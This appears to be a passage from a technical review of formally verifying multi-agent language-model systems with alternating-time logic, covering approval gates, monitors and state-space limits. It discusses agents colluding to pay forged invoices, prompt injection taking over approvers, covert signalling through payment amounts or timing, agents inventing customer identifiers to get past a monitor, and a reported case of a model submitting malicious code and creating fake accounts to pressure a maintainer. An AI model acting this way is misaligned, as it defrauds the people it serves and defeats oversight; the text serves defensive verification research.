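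### Letting the language model choose any permitted action

A model of the agents' text would be far too large to check. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a systematic review of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) point out that a language model chooses among about 100,000 tokens at every step. At the level of tool calls, the worker in the example has only a few choices: file a genuine request, file a forged one, send a message or wait.

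In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) apply this idea to the software layer that connects a language model to the outside world. They write the layer in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and represent the language model as a function without a body. Only the function's return type, *Action*, is specified, so any proof has to cover every possible value of that type. Programmers call this treatment "havoc".

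A safety policy in their framework is a condition Π(s, a, e, s′) on a single step. Here s is the state before the step, a the action that the language model chose, e the resulting external effect and s′ the state afterwards. For example, if e is a payment, s must contain a signature. Moon and Varshney prove that the real software satisfies its policy on every step if three conditions hold:

1. A simplified model of the software satisfies its own policy for every sequence of actions.
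2. The simplified model can match every run of the real software step by step, with the same actions and matching effects.
3. Whenever a step of the simplified model satisfies its policy, the matching step of the real software satisfies the real policy.

The proof uses the same simulation argument as variable abstraction. An agent may attempt a forbidden action, but the software must prevent the attempt from having any effect.

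Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a very small agent framework. Language models wrote the specification and the proof, and Dafny checked the proof.

In ATL terms, the result is a universal property, AG(policy), so it rules out a violation by any coalition whose members all act through the verified software. However, ordinary simulation does not preserve statements about particular coalitions.

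The guarantee also assumes what Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity, which means that every external effect must pass through the modelled interface. A bug in the operating system could break this assumption. They mention Copy Fail, a Linux flaw that let programs gain extra privileges and went unnoticed for nearly a decade. An agent that may run its own code is also hard to cover, since the single action "run this program" can have any effect the sandbox permits.

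### How to read a verdict

Free choice gives these verdicts for the invoice system:

| Formula | Verdict | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| AG(large payment → supervisor signed) | true | no language model can get a large payment past the supervisor through the payment service |
| ⟨⟨worker, approver⟩⟩F bad | true | the permissions allow the pair to pay a small forged request |
| ⟨⟨approver⟩⟩G¬bad | true | the approver could block every forged request, but may not |
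| AF paid | false | the agents may choose to do nothing |

The second verdict means that the permissions allow the two agents to collude, not that they will. The company can change the permissions to prevent this, or keep them and monitor the agents.

The third row is the most likely to mislead, because the approver's strategy is to refuse every request and nothing forces a language model to follow it. The analysis should therefore treat a language-model agent as a possible source of harm, but not rely on it to prevent harm. If safety depends on the approver following a rule, the company should write that rule into the payment service, where a universal check can cover it.

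The last row shows another drawback of free choice. An agent that can take any permitted action can also wait forever, so the checker can't prove that useful work will get done. The modeller could assume that agents eventually act, but would need evidence from the agents themselves to support this.

Free choice simplifies modelling prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in text that an agent reads. The modeller does not need to describe how the text influences the agent, because the model already allows every permitted action. The modeller must still choose the right coalition. The formula ⟨⟨outsider⟩⟩F bad is false, because the worker and the approver can both refuse to cooperate. If an invoice with hidden instructions reaches both of them, though, the relevant formula is ⟨⟨outsider, worker, approver⟩⟩F bad. This formula is true, so requiring two agents to approve a payment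 gives little protection against text that can take over both.

Assuming that agents rationally pursue the goals they are given can reduce false alarms, but the assumption may hold for one language model and fail for another. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, tested this assumption in an auction among three agents that valued an item at 40, 65 and 90. The highest bidder won but paid only the second-highest bid, so bidding one's true value was the best strategy whatever the others did. They ran 30 auctions with each of two language models, and the item always went to the agent that valued it most. That agent bid exactly 90 every time with Llama 4 Scout, but only once with Llama 3.1 8B, where its bids ranged from 75 to 100.

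Both are weak models by the standards of late 2026, and stronger ones may bid more consistently. But a verdict that relied on rational bidding would have been justified for only one of the two. Replacing the model behind an agent could therefore invalidate the verdict even if the permissions and auction rules stayed the same.

### What researchers have checked so far

Dantas and colleagues searched for studies from 2022 to 2026 on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour in language-model agents, and included 38. Only two of these verify multi-agent systems, and neither uses ATL. One uses a single automaton for the whole system to check how a language model assigns tasks to factory robots. The other, AgentVerify, places a language model inside one finite-state machine.

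The review also compares seven verification and enforcement systems by the risks they address. None explicitly tested risks that arise between agents, and only Agentproof addresses them even in part. Dantas and colleagues warn that checking each agent separately can't reveal collusion, because collusion depends on how the agents act together.

The review may have missed relevant work. One person selected the studies, and a repeat search in September 2026 found ten eligible papers that the original search should have included. It also found an English-to-ATL translator by Aruta and colleagues, which appeared too late for the original search. The translator produces formulas, not models of deployments. In the strategy-finding work by Aruta and colleagues, a language model helps solve a game but is not one of the players.

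In *AgentVerify*, Fang (2026) models the language model as able to make any available choice within a state machine of about 120 states. The states record events such as a tool call or a request for human approval. Fang provides 23 templates for safety rules in linear temporal logic (LTL), although Dantas and colleagues describe the logic as CTL. LTL has the temporal operators of ATL but no coalition operators.

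In Fang's experiments, agents based on GPT-4 Turbo worked through 15 scenarios, and the program compared the recorded runs with the rules instead of exploring every run of this machine. It reached 86.67% accuracy, against 80% for a simpler method that checks each action separately. The difference is one scenario and was not statistically significant.

A version that monitored the agents as they ran reached only 6.67%. Fang attributes this to violations that spanned more steps than the monitor tracked. One difficult scenario, for instance, consists of reading a file, transforming the data and then emailing it to someone who should not have it, steps that each look harmless on their own.

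### Rules that allow approval after the fact

Some of the published rules would not prevent the harm they seem to address. One of Fang's templates is

G(critical action → F[1,k] human confirmation)

One template in the library requires a human to confirm a critical action within k steps after the agent has taken it. An agent that deletes a database and then asks for confirmation satisfies this rule if the human agrees. Another template requires approval immediately before a high-risk tool call, so the result depends on which template the user picks.

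Xavier and colleagues' "deploy approval" rule for software releases has the same problem. It is written as *deploy → F approve*, which puts the approval after the release. The automaton that checks this rule reports a violation only if a second release happens before an approval, so a workflow that releases software once without any approval passes. Deleting the human-review nodes and searching for a path to the release tool tests the intended order.

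A language model that translates requirements into formulas can make such errors harder to notice. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which GPT-4o turned English descriptions into planning problems for a conventional solver. Its output was well formed in 96.1% of cases but had the right meaning in only 24.8%. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%. One tool for translating requirements into LTL was correct 44.4% of the time on its own and 86.11% when users could correct it. Newer models did better on ATL in Aruta and colleagues' tests, but a formula can still give false assurance if nobody checks what it means.

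### Free text as a hidden channel

A finite model needs a finite set of messages, but language-model agents can write anything to each other. Suppose the modeller represents the worker's messages to the approver as "request filed" and "request withdrawn". The real messages could also contain a plan for a fraud, a confidential file or a password.

The plan and the file cause no difficulty for a plain ATL question about suspects, because the check assumes that the suspects have full information about the state, which already includes anything they could tell each other.

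Omitting a communication channel from the model can make a formula about knowledge true by mistake. Suppose a subordinate agent s wants to report an improper order without the orchestrator o learning who reported it. In a model without free text, o may be unable to find out, even with the help of another agent a, so the formula ¬⟨⟨o, a⟩⟩F K_o(s reported) can be true. In the real system, a could tell o if a saw the report. A conservative model therefore includes, for every pair of agents that can exchange text, an action for passing on everything the sender has observed.

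Passwords and access tokens give the recipient new actions as well as new information. If the supervisor's signing key appears in a file that the worker can read, the worker may be able to sign large payments itself. The model needs a variable for who holds each credential, and each agent's available actions have to depend on it. Otherwise, a property proved for all coalitions of the modelled agents may still fail in the real system. Of the seven systems that Dantas and colleagues compared, six do not address credentials and one addresses them only partly.

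Restricting agents to structured messages narrows the channel but does not close it. If the worker can choose the last two digits of the amount in a payment request, each request can carry one of 100 signals, or more than six bits. Ten requests could carry a random eight-character password. The timing of a request can also carry information.

For confidential data, a coarse model is often enough. One variable records whether an agent has read the data, and once it has, the model treats any text the agent sends as possibly containing the data. This would catch the scenario with the emailed file without modelling what the messages say. It would also raise a false alarm whenever an agent reads a confidential file and then sends an unrelated message.

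### Plans made at run time

Static tools such as Agentproof need a complete workflow before the system starts. Dantas and colleagues see this as a major limitation because most deployed agents decide their next steps as they go.

Free choice removes much of this problem. A plan is a sequence of actions, and the game already contains every sequence that the permissions allow, so the checker does not need the plan as input. However, the game also contains many sequences that no sensible agent would follow, which can increase the number of states and false alarms.

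An agent may change the rules of the game as part of its plan, for example by installing a new tool, obtaining another permission or editing its own workflow. Xavier and colleagues note that a verdict about the old workflow may no longer hold after such a change, so the new workflow must be checked again. Rechecking is practical when a check takes milliseconds. If checks are slower, designers can forbid such changes or include a limited set of them as actions in the original model.

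### Likelihood

If an approver signs one forged request in a thousand, a company that receives 10,000 forgeries should expect to pay about ten of them. If the approver signs one in a billion, the company will probably pay none. AG¬bad is false in both cases, because the game allows the approver to sign a forgery.

One solution is to estimate the probabilities from the agents' behaviour. *AgentGuard* (2025) presents a program that observes an agent's inputs and outputs and groups them into events. It uses these events to learn a Markov decision process, a model in which each action leads to possible next states with certain probabilities. A probabilistic model checker then computes the risk while the agent runs.

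ProbGuard, one of the systems in Dantas and colleagues' review, learns a similar model from recorded runs. In tests on autonomous driving, it warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds in advance without false alarms. In household tasks, it reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37%, and the agents still completed 80.4% of their tasks.

Probabilities learned from recorded runs describe how agents behaved in the past. A new model version, a different prompt or an attacker's message could change them immediately. Agents that cooperate in a fraud only when a rare opportunity arises might leave no sign of it in those runs. Learned probabilities are therefore better suited to modelling accidents than deliberate attacks.

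Probabilistic ATL can combine chance with free choice. *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems for Ballistic Rocket Flight* (2025) applies it to a rocket, using agents with limited information and no memory. A model of the invoice system could assign probabilities to network failures, which engineers can measure, and leave the language models free to choose. The checker would then compute the risk under the language models' worst possible behaviour.

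### Checking messages while the system runs

A monitor can check each message or action just before it takes effect, instead of exploring every state beforehand. Albayaydh and Zhao's August 2026 framework does this for negotiations over Agent2Agent, a standard for communication between AI agents. Each negotiation has a list of allowed message types and a set of rules. For example, every offer must advance the turn number by one, and nobody may change the deadline. If a message breaks a rule, the monitor returns it to the sender. If an offer looks like a mistake but breaks no rule, the monitor flags it and passes it on.

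In the main experiment, two agents divided 100 units each of two goods. Each agent valued a different good twice as highly as the other good, so the best outcome was for each to take all of its preferred good. An even split achieved 75% of the possible joint value. There were 30 negotiations for each model and condition:

| Model | Condition | Agreements | Average share of the possible value | Standard deviation |
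|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | fixed message format | 100% | 75.8% | 15.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | fixed format and monitor | 100% | 78.2% | 8.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | fixed message format | 100% | 83.5% | 6.6 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | fixed format and monitor | 100% | 82.8% | 5.8 points |

The monitor made the outcomes more uniform, especially for the weaker model, but had little effect on the average. In a task with three agents, only 1 of 24 attempts to divide up a set of jobs succeeded. Albayaydh and Zhao suspect that the strict format and the need for unanimous agreement were too difficult for the model.

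They describe the monitor as deliberately simpler than model checking, since it proves nothing about runs that have not happened. It can also miss collusion in runs that do happen. Suppose bidders a, b and c in the auction value the item at 40, 65 and 90. If everyone bids honestly, c wins and pays 65. But if b agrees to bid 0, c wins and pays only 40. Every message is still valid, and the price still follows from the bids according to the rules.

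An ATL check could find this possibility before any auction takes place. The formula

⟨⟨b, c⟩⟩F(closed ∧ (bid of a < 90 → c wins ∧ price = bid of a))

is true, because c can bid 90 while b bids 0. Neither b nor c can guarantee this outcome alone. The result would tell the designers that valid messages are not enough to rule out collusion.

Blocking individual actions can also leave other routes open. Dantas and colleagues discuss a study in which agents served customers by calling tools, and a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of the tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked one route, they often invented customer identifiers to get past authentication checks. If the game includes the monitor's rules, a model checker can search for such routes in advance.

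A monitor can do better if it helps the agent find a permitted action. Agent-C, another system in the review, steers the language model towards a valid tool call as it writes one. With GPT-5, this raised compliance with the rules from 83.7% to 100% and task success from 66.1% to 70.6%.

Monitoring and model checking can also support each other. A proof covers only the actions and agents in the model, but a monitor can raise an alarm when the real system does something the model does not contain.

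### When one agent can become several

ATL assumes a fixed list of agents. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute described a case that shows how strong this assumption is. During a test in July, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported no resulting harm.

For example, a simplified project might accept a change once three accounts have endorsed it. If a modeller lists one contributor and three users, each with one account, the formula ⟨⟨contributor⟩⟩F accepted is false because the users can withhold their endorsements. But if the contributor can create accounts, this fixed list makes the project look safer than it is, because the contributor can endorse its own change three times and make the formula true.

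Accounts are better modelled as resources than as agents, with the state recording who controls each one. The modeller can include a fixed number of inactive accounts and an action that activates one and gives control of it to the agent taking the action. The same method works for an orchestrator that starts additional language-model agents. When checking a coalition, the modeller should include every agent that its members could start. The fixed number keeps the model finite, but the verdict holds only if the real system enforces the same limit on new accounts or agents.

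Other logics let the number of agents vary. *Logic-based specification and verification of homogeneous dynamic multi-agent systems* (De Masellis and Goranko, 2020) models agents that all have the same actions. The next state depends only on how many agents take each action, and the number of agents can change at every step. The paper's extension of ATL can express that n agents under common control can guarantee an outcome against m others, where n and m may be fixed numbers or variables.

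One property to check is whether, for any number m of honest accounts, some number n of fake accounts can get the change accepted. If three endorsements are enough, n = 3 always works. If endorsements have to outnumber objections, the attacker needs n = m + 1. The property is true under both rules, but the second requires more fake accounts as the project grows. A limit on new accounts would help much more under the second rule.

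This logic is a poor fit for coercion, where one particular agent threatens another, because its agents are interchangeable. *Formal Verification of Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2019) studies systems that agents can join and leave during a run. It shows that verifying these systems is undecidable in general but decidable for a restricted class. Its formulas can describe what agents know, but not what a coalition can force. Checking whether an agent could use newly created accounts to identify and punish someone who disobeys would require formulas that describe both.

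## How many AI agents could be checked together?

By a rough calculation, a model checker could cover about five to ten language-model agents if the model tracks each one separately. If the agents are interchangeable and the model only counts how many are in each local state, the checker could cover more than two hundred with the same memory. These figures are only illustrative because they depend on a made-up payment system and an assumed limit on the number of states.

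### An illustrative estimate

Suppose n workers share one approver and one budget. Each worker has no request, a genuine request pending, a forged request pending or a paid request. Its inbox is empty or holds the message "signed" or "refused", so each worker has k = 4 × 3 = 12 local states. The approver has five states and the remaining budget has ten levels, so the shared part has c = 50 states. The system then has at most c · kⁿ global states.

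Let the limit be N = 10⁸ states, which is near where the published Uppaal runs ended. The largest postal-voting model that Jamroga and Kim fully checked without abstraction had 34 million states, and later runs on a server reached 300 million symbolic states. Solving c · kⁿ ≤ N for n gives

n ≤ log(N/c) / log k

Here N/c is 2 million. For k = 12, the right-hand side is about 5.8, so the limit is five workers. Five workers produce up to 12.4 million states, and six produce up to 149 million. Leaving out the inboxes reduces k to 4 and raises the limit to ten workers.

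| What the model records about each worker | k | Workers within 10⁸ states | Workers within 10¹¹ states |
|---|---|---|---|
| request and inbox | 12 | 5 | 8 |
| request and one yes-or-no fact | 8 | 6 | 10 |
| request only | 4 | 10 | 15 |
| busy or idle | 2 | 20 | 30 |

Multiplying the limit by 1,000 adds log 1,000 / log k workers, or about three for k = 12 and five for k = 4. Removing the inboxes therefore helps more than using a computer with a thousand times the memory. But variable abstraction is guaranteed to preserve only universal properties, so a coalition may have different abilities in the smaller model than in the original.

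The estimate is probably too high. In the earlier voting and learning-agent models, each added agent multiplied the number of states by 22 to 124 before abstraction and by 7 to 19 afterwards. Replacing k with those factors and keeping c at 50 would lower the limit to three or four workers before abstraction and four to seven afterwards. The estimated doubling from five workers to ten also slightly exceeds the published gains, which Kim and colleagues describe as "almost double". However, c · kⁿ counts every combination of local states, and a real system may never reach many of them.

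### Counting workers instead of tracking them

If the workers are interchangeable, the modeller can use counter abstraction. With k = 4, the number of states is then at most

50 × C(n + 3, 3)

This stays below 10⁸ for up to 226 workers. The gain is much smaller when each worker has more local states. With k = 12, counting raises the limit from 5 workers to only 12.

Counting discards the workers' identities, so the model can represent "one worker has a forged request pending" but not "worker 7 has a forged request pending". It cannot show which worker holds a password or saw a confidential file, and it rules out any strategy that depends on a worker's identity, such as refusing worker 7's requests and signing everyone else's.

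*No big deal* (Dyrkolbotn, Kaźmierczak and colleagues, 2012) shows how much a system can change when agents have roles and the next state depends only on how many agents in each role choose each action. In its first example, a controller manages a tunnel for any number of trains, which all have the same role. The controller cannot tell the trains apart, so it has to grant permission to all of them or none. Any train can order the one in the tunnel to leave, because the model doesn't record which train is inside. To let the controller deal with a particular train, the paper adds a privileged role and a separate copy of most of the model for each train.

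A payment model could similarly track a few suspects individually and count the rest. With k = 4, tracking two suspects reduces the limit from 226 workers to 90, and tracking three reduces it to 58. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues recommend choosing roles while building the model, because finding the best roles in a finished model might be as hard as checking it.

Some questions can be answered without storing the counts in the state. De Masellis and Goranko model a fortress with three entry points and only two states, *held* and *captured*. Conditions on the numbers of attackers and defenders determine the next state. A full garrison at an entry point withstands any number of attackers, and the fortress falls only if all three points fail at once. The defenders can therefore hold it forever if they have enough soldiers for one full garrison. Two states are enough because the outcome of each round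 depends only on how many soldiers go to each entry point in that round.

### A run with 950 agents

Deployments can already far exceed these limits. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (September 2026) reported a discovery by Claude agents with only high-level direction from scientists. About 950 agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours.

If each of 950 agents had only two local states, say busy and idle, there would be 2⁹⁵⁰ combinations, or about 10²⁸⁶. The limit of 10⁸ states allows 20 such agents along with the shared part. Each doubling of the limit adds one more agent, so reaching 950 would take 930 doublings.

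If 950 agents were interchangeable, the model would only need to count how many were in each local state. With two local states per agent, there would be 951 possible sets of counts, and about 48,000 global states once the shared part is included. Three local states per agent would give 23 million global states, which is still small enough to check, but four would give 7.2 billion, which is too many. Checking 950 agents together is therefore conceivable if they are interchangeable and have very simple local states, but probably not if each agent's own findings affect what it does next.

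### What the number of states leaves out

A model with few enough states can still have too many transitions to check. In Uppaal, each state has few outgoing transitions because agents mostly move one at a time, but in a concurrent game structure all agents choose at once. If ten workers have three actions each and the approver has two, a state can have 3¹⁰ × 2 = 118,098 joint choices. The ten-worker model has 52 million states, so it could have about 6 trillion transitions. The time for an ATL check is proportional to that number, even when every agent can see the whole state.

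Roles also reduce the number of combinations to check. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues consider six trains that vote on which of them may ask to enter the tunnel. The trains can vote in 46,656 ways, but with roles only the vote totals matter, and there are 462 possible sets of totals. The check takes quadratic rather than linear time in the number of grouped choices, because different choices by a coalition can lead to the same totals. Even so, they prove that the standard algorithm is never slower with roles than without them.

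When agents can't see the whole state, the checker must also search for uniform strategies. If each worker in the five-worker model sees only its own local state and has three actions, the five workers have 3⁶⁰ (about 4 × 10²⁸) combinations of memoryless strategies, although the model has only 12.4 million states. Pruning may rule out most of these combinations quickly, as it did in the Selene study, but we can't predict whether it will from the number of states.

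Message contents add even more states. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a two-token message has 10¹⁰ possible contents, a hundred times the limit on states. The model has to replace the text with a few facts, and even these add many states. Suppose the model leaves out the inboxes but records, for every ordered pair of workers, whether the first has passed its information to the second. This takes n(n − 1) yes-or-no variables for n workers. The limit then falls from ten workers to four, because a fifth would bring the total to about 54 billion states.

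### How many coalitions need a check?

Ten workers and an approver can form 2¹¹ = 2,048 coalitions, including the empty one. With 226 workers, there are about 10⁶⁸ coalitions of workers alone, but a single check can often cover nearly all of them.

When every agent sees the whole state, testing the largest suspected coalition is enough, because adding members never reduces what a coalition can force. The original members can keep using a winning strategy, which works whatever the new members do.

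*A Logic of Inability* (Wang, 2026) studies this principle in one-round games with full information, using an operator that means "this coalition cannot ensure this outcome". Inability also carries over from weaker goals to stronger ones. If a coalition cannot force any forged payment at all, it cannot force one above €10,000. An auditor can therefore start with the largest suspected coalition and the broadest definition of harm.

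The argument does not work in the other direction. Even checking every pair cannot rule out a dangerous group of three.

In a system that requires the approver's signature, one check should show that the ten workers together cannot pay a forged request. That result covers all 1,024 coalitions of workers. If the check instead shows that they can, the auditor can remove workers one at a time, putting a worker back whenever the remaining workers cannot pay the request without it. Ten further checks are enough to find a coalition in which every member is necessary. There may be other such coalitions, and finding all of them could take many more checks.

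If the workers are interchangeable, only the size of the coalition matters. An auditor can then use binary search to find the smallest dangerous size, which takes at most eight checks for 226 workers.

### When the largest coalition is not enough

Hidden information can break this rule. *Knowledge Sharing in Coalitions* (Jiang, Zhang and Perrussel, 2015) gives an example with a ball under one of two shells. One guesser sees where the ball goes and picks a shell, so she can win alone. A second guesser sees nothing and has no choice to make. Under most definitions of ability with hidden information, the two together cannot win, because their plan must also succeed from positions that only the second guesser considers possible.

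The problem appears only after the ball is hidden. At the start of the game, both guessers know the position, and the informed guesser's plan works for the pair. Jamroga and colleagues note that subjective and objective ability are the same at a state the coalition knows for certain it is in, provided the goal contains no further coalition operators. Objective ability requires success only from the actual state, so adding members cannot remove it. If every agent knows the configuration in which a deployment starts, testing the largest coalition is therefore enough for such a goal at the start. Checks that begin midway through a run may still need to test the smaller coalitions separately.

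Jiang and colleagues propose another definition, in which coalition members pool what they know before acting. A larger coalition then always keeps the powers of the smaller coalitions within it. This definition suits suspected language-model agents that can write freely to each other. It is also cautious if they can't, because pooling knowledge can only make the suspects stronger. For defenders it would be too optimistic, since they may have no way to share what they know.

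### Long plans and many agents

The review by Dantas and colleagues also examines how the cost of verification grows with the length of a plan and the number of agents. They conclude that the two costs add to each other. The published limits they list are mostly for single agents:

| Method | Limit reported in the review |
|---|---|
| checking a plan against LTL rules | plans of 5 to 30 actions |
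| checking the graph of a single-agent workflow | 5,000 nodes in under a second |
| monitoring each action as it happens | milliseconds per rule, not tested with several agents |
| ATL with full information | no test among the studies reviewed |

According to the review, plan length is limited because the state space grows exponentially with it. With three choices at each step, there are about 2 × 10¹⁴ plans of 30 actions. A game model can avoid this growth if its states don't record the history. The payment model covers runs of any length, because long runs keep returning to the same states.

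Checking becomes harder again if agents need to remember their past actions. If each worker in the ten-worker model also stores its last two actions, the number of local states per worker rises from 4 to as many as 36, and the limit falls to four workers. Language-model agents usually keep far longer records in their context.

Dantas and colleagues describe model checking ATL as polynomial with full information and undecidable with hidden information. The polynomial result assumes a fixed number of agents, and the undecidability result assumes perfect recall. *On the Expressiveness and Complexity of ATL* (Laroussinie, Markey and Oreiby, 2008) shows that checking concurrent game structures with full information is Δ₃P-complete when the number of agents is part of the input. An earlier result had placed this problem in Σ₂P, a class that Δ₃P includes.

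The review also calls full-information ATL the least realistic of its options for language-model agents, because these agents usually can't see each other's internal state. This objection applies to findings that defenders can enforce an outcome, but not to findings that suspects can't.

### Which parts of a deployment fit?

Coercion is among the hardest properties to check within the limit. The model has to include the orchestrator, the subordinate it threatens and anyone who might report disobedience, along with what each of them knows. It can't replace these agents with a count of how many are in each state, because the orchestrator needs to know whom to punish. A realistic check would probably cover only a few such agents.

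An approval gate is much easier to check. In the invoice system from the previous section, a request is genuine or forged, and small or large. It is unsent, pending, paid or blocked. The approver and the supervisor have each signed it or not. This gives at most 2 × 2 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 64 states. If any worker may take any permitted action at any time, the model needs no local states for the workers. In effect k is 1, so the number of workers doesn't affect the number of states. A check that no large payment goes through without the supervisor's signature would then cover 950 workers as easily as one. If the payment service treats requests independently, the same check would also cover any number of requests.

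This works only if the service applies the same rules to every worker. A personal spending limit, for example, would require a variable for each worker, and the exponential growth would return.

A payment protocol with a shared budget also fits, but the limit applies to the number of open requests instead of the number of agents. If each request is either genuine or forged and has one of four statuses, it has eight possible states. With the 50 shared states from the estimate, the limit allows six open requests at once. A service that handles one request at a time needs only 400 states.

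If workers do need their own local states, Kouvaros and Lomuscio's method might still cover any number of them in a single check, because a gate that admits one request at a time resembles the train tunnel they studied. The gate would have to meet their conditions on locks, and each agent would have to see only its own local state. They explain that the problem would be undecidable with fully informed agents, because those agents could know how many others there are.
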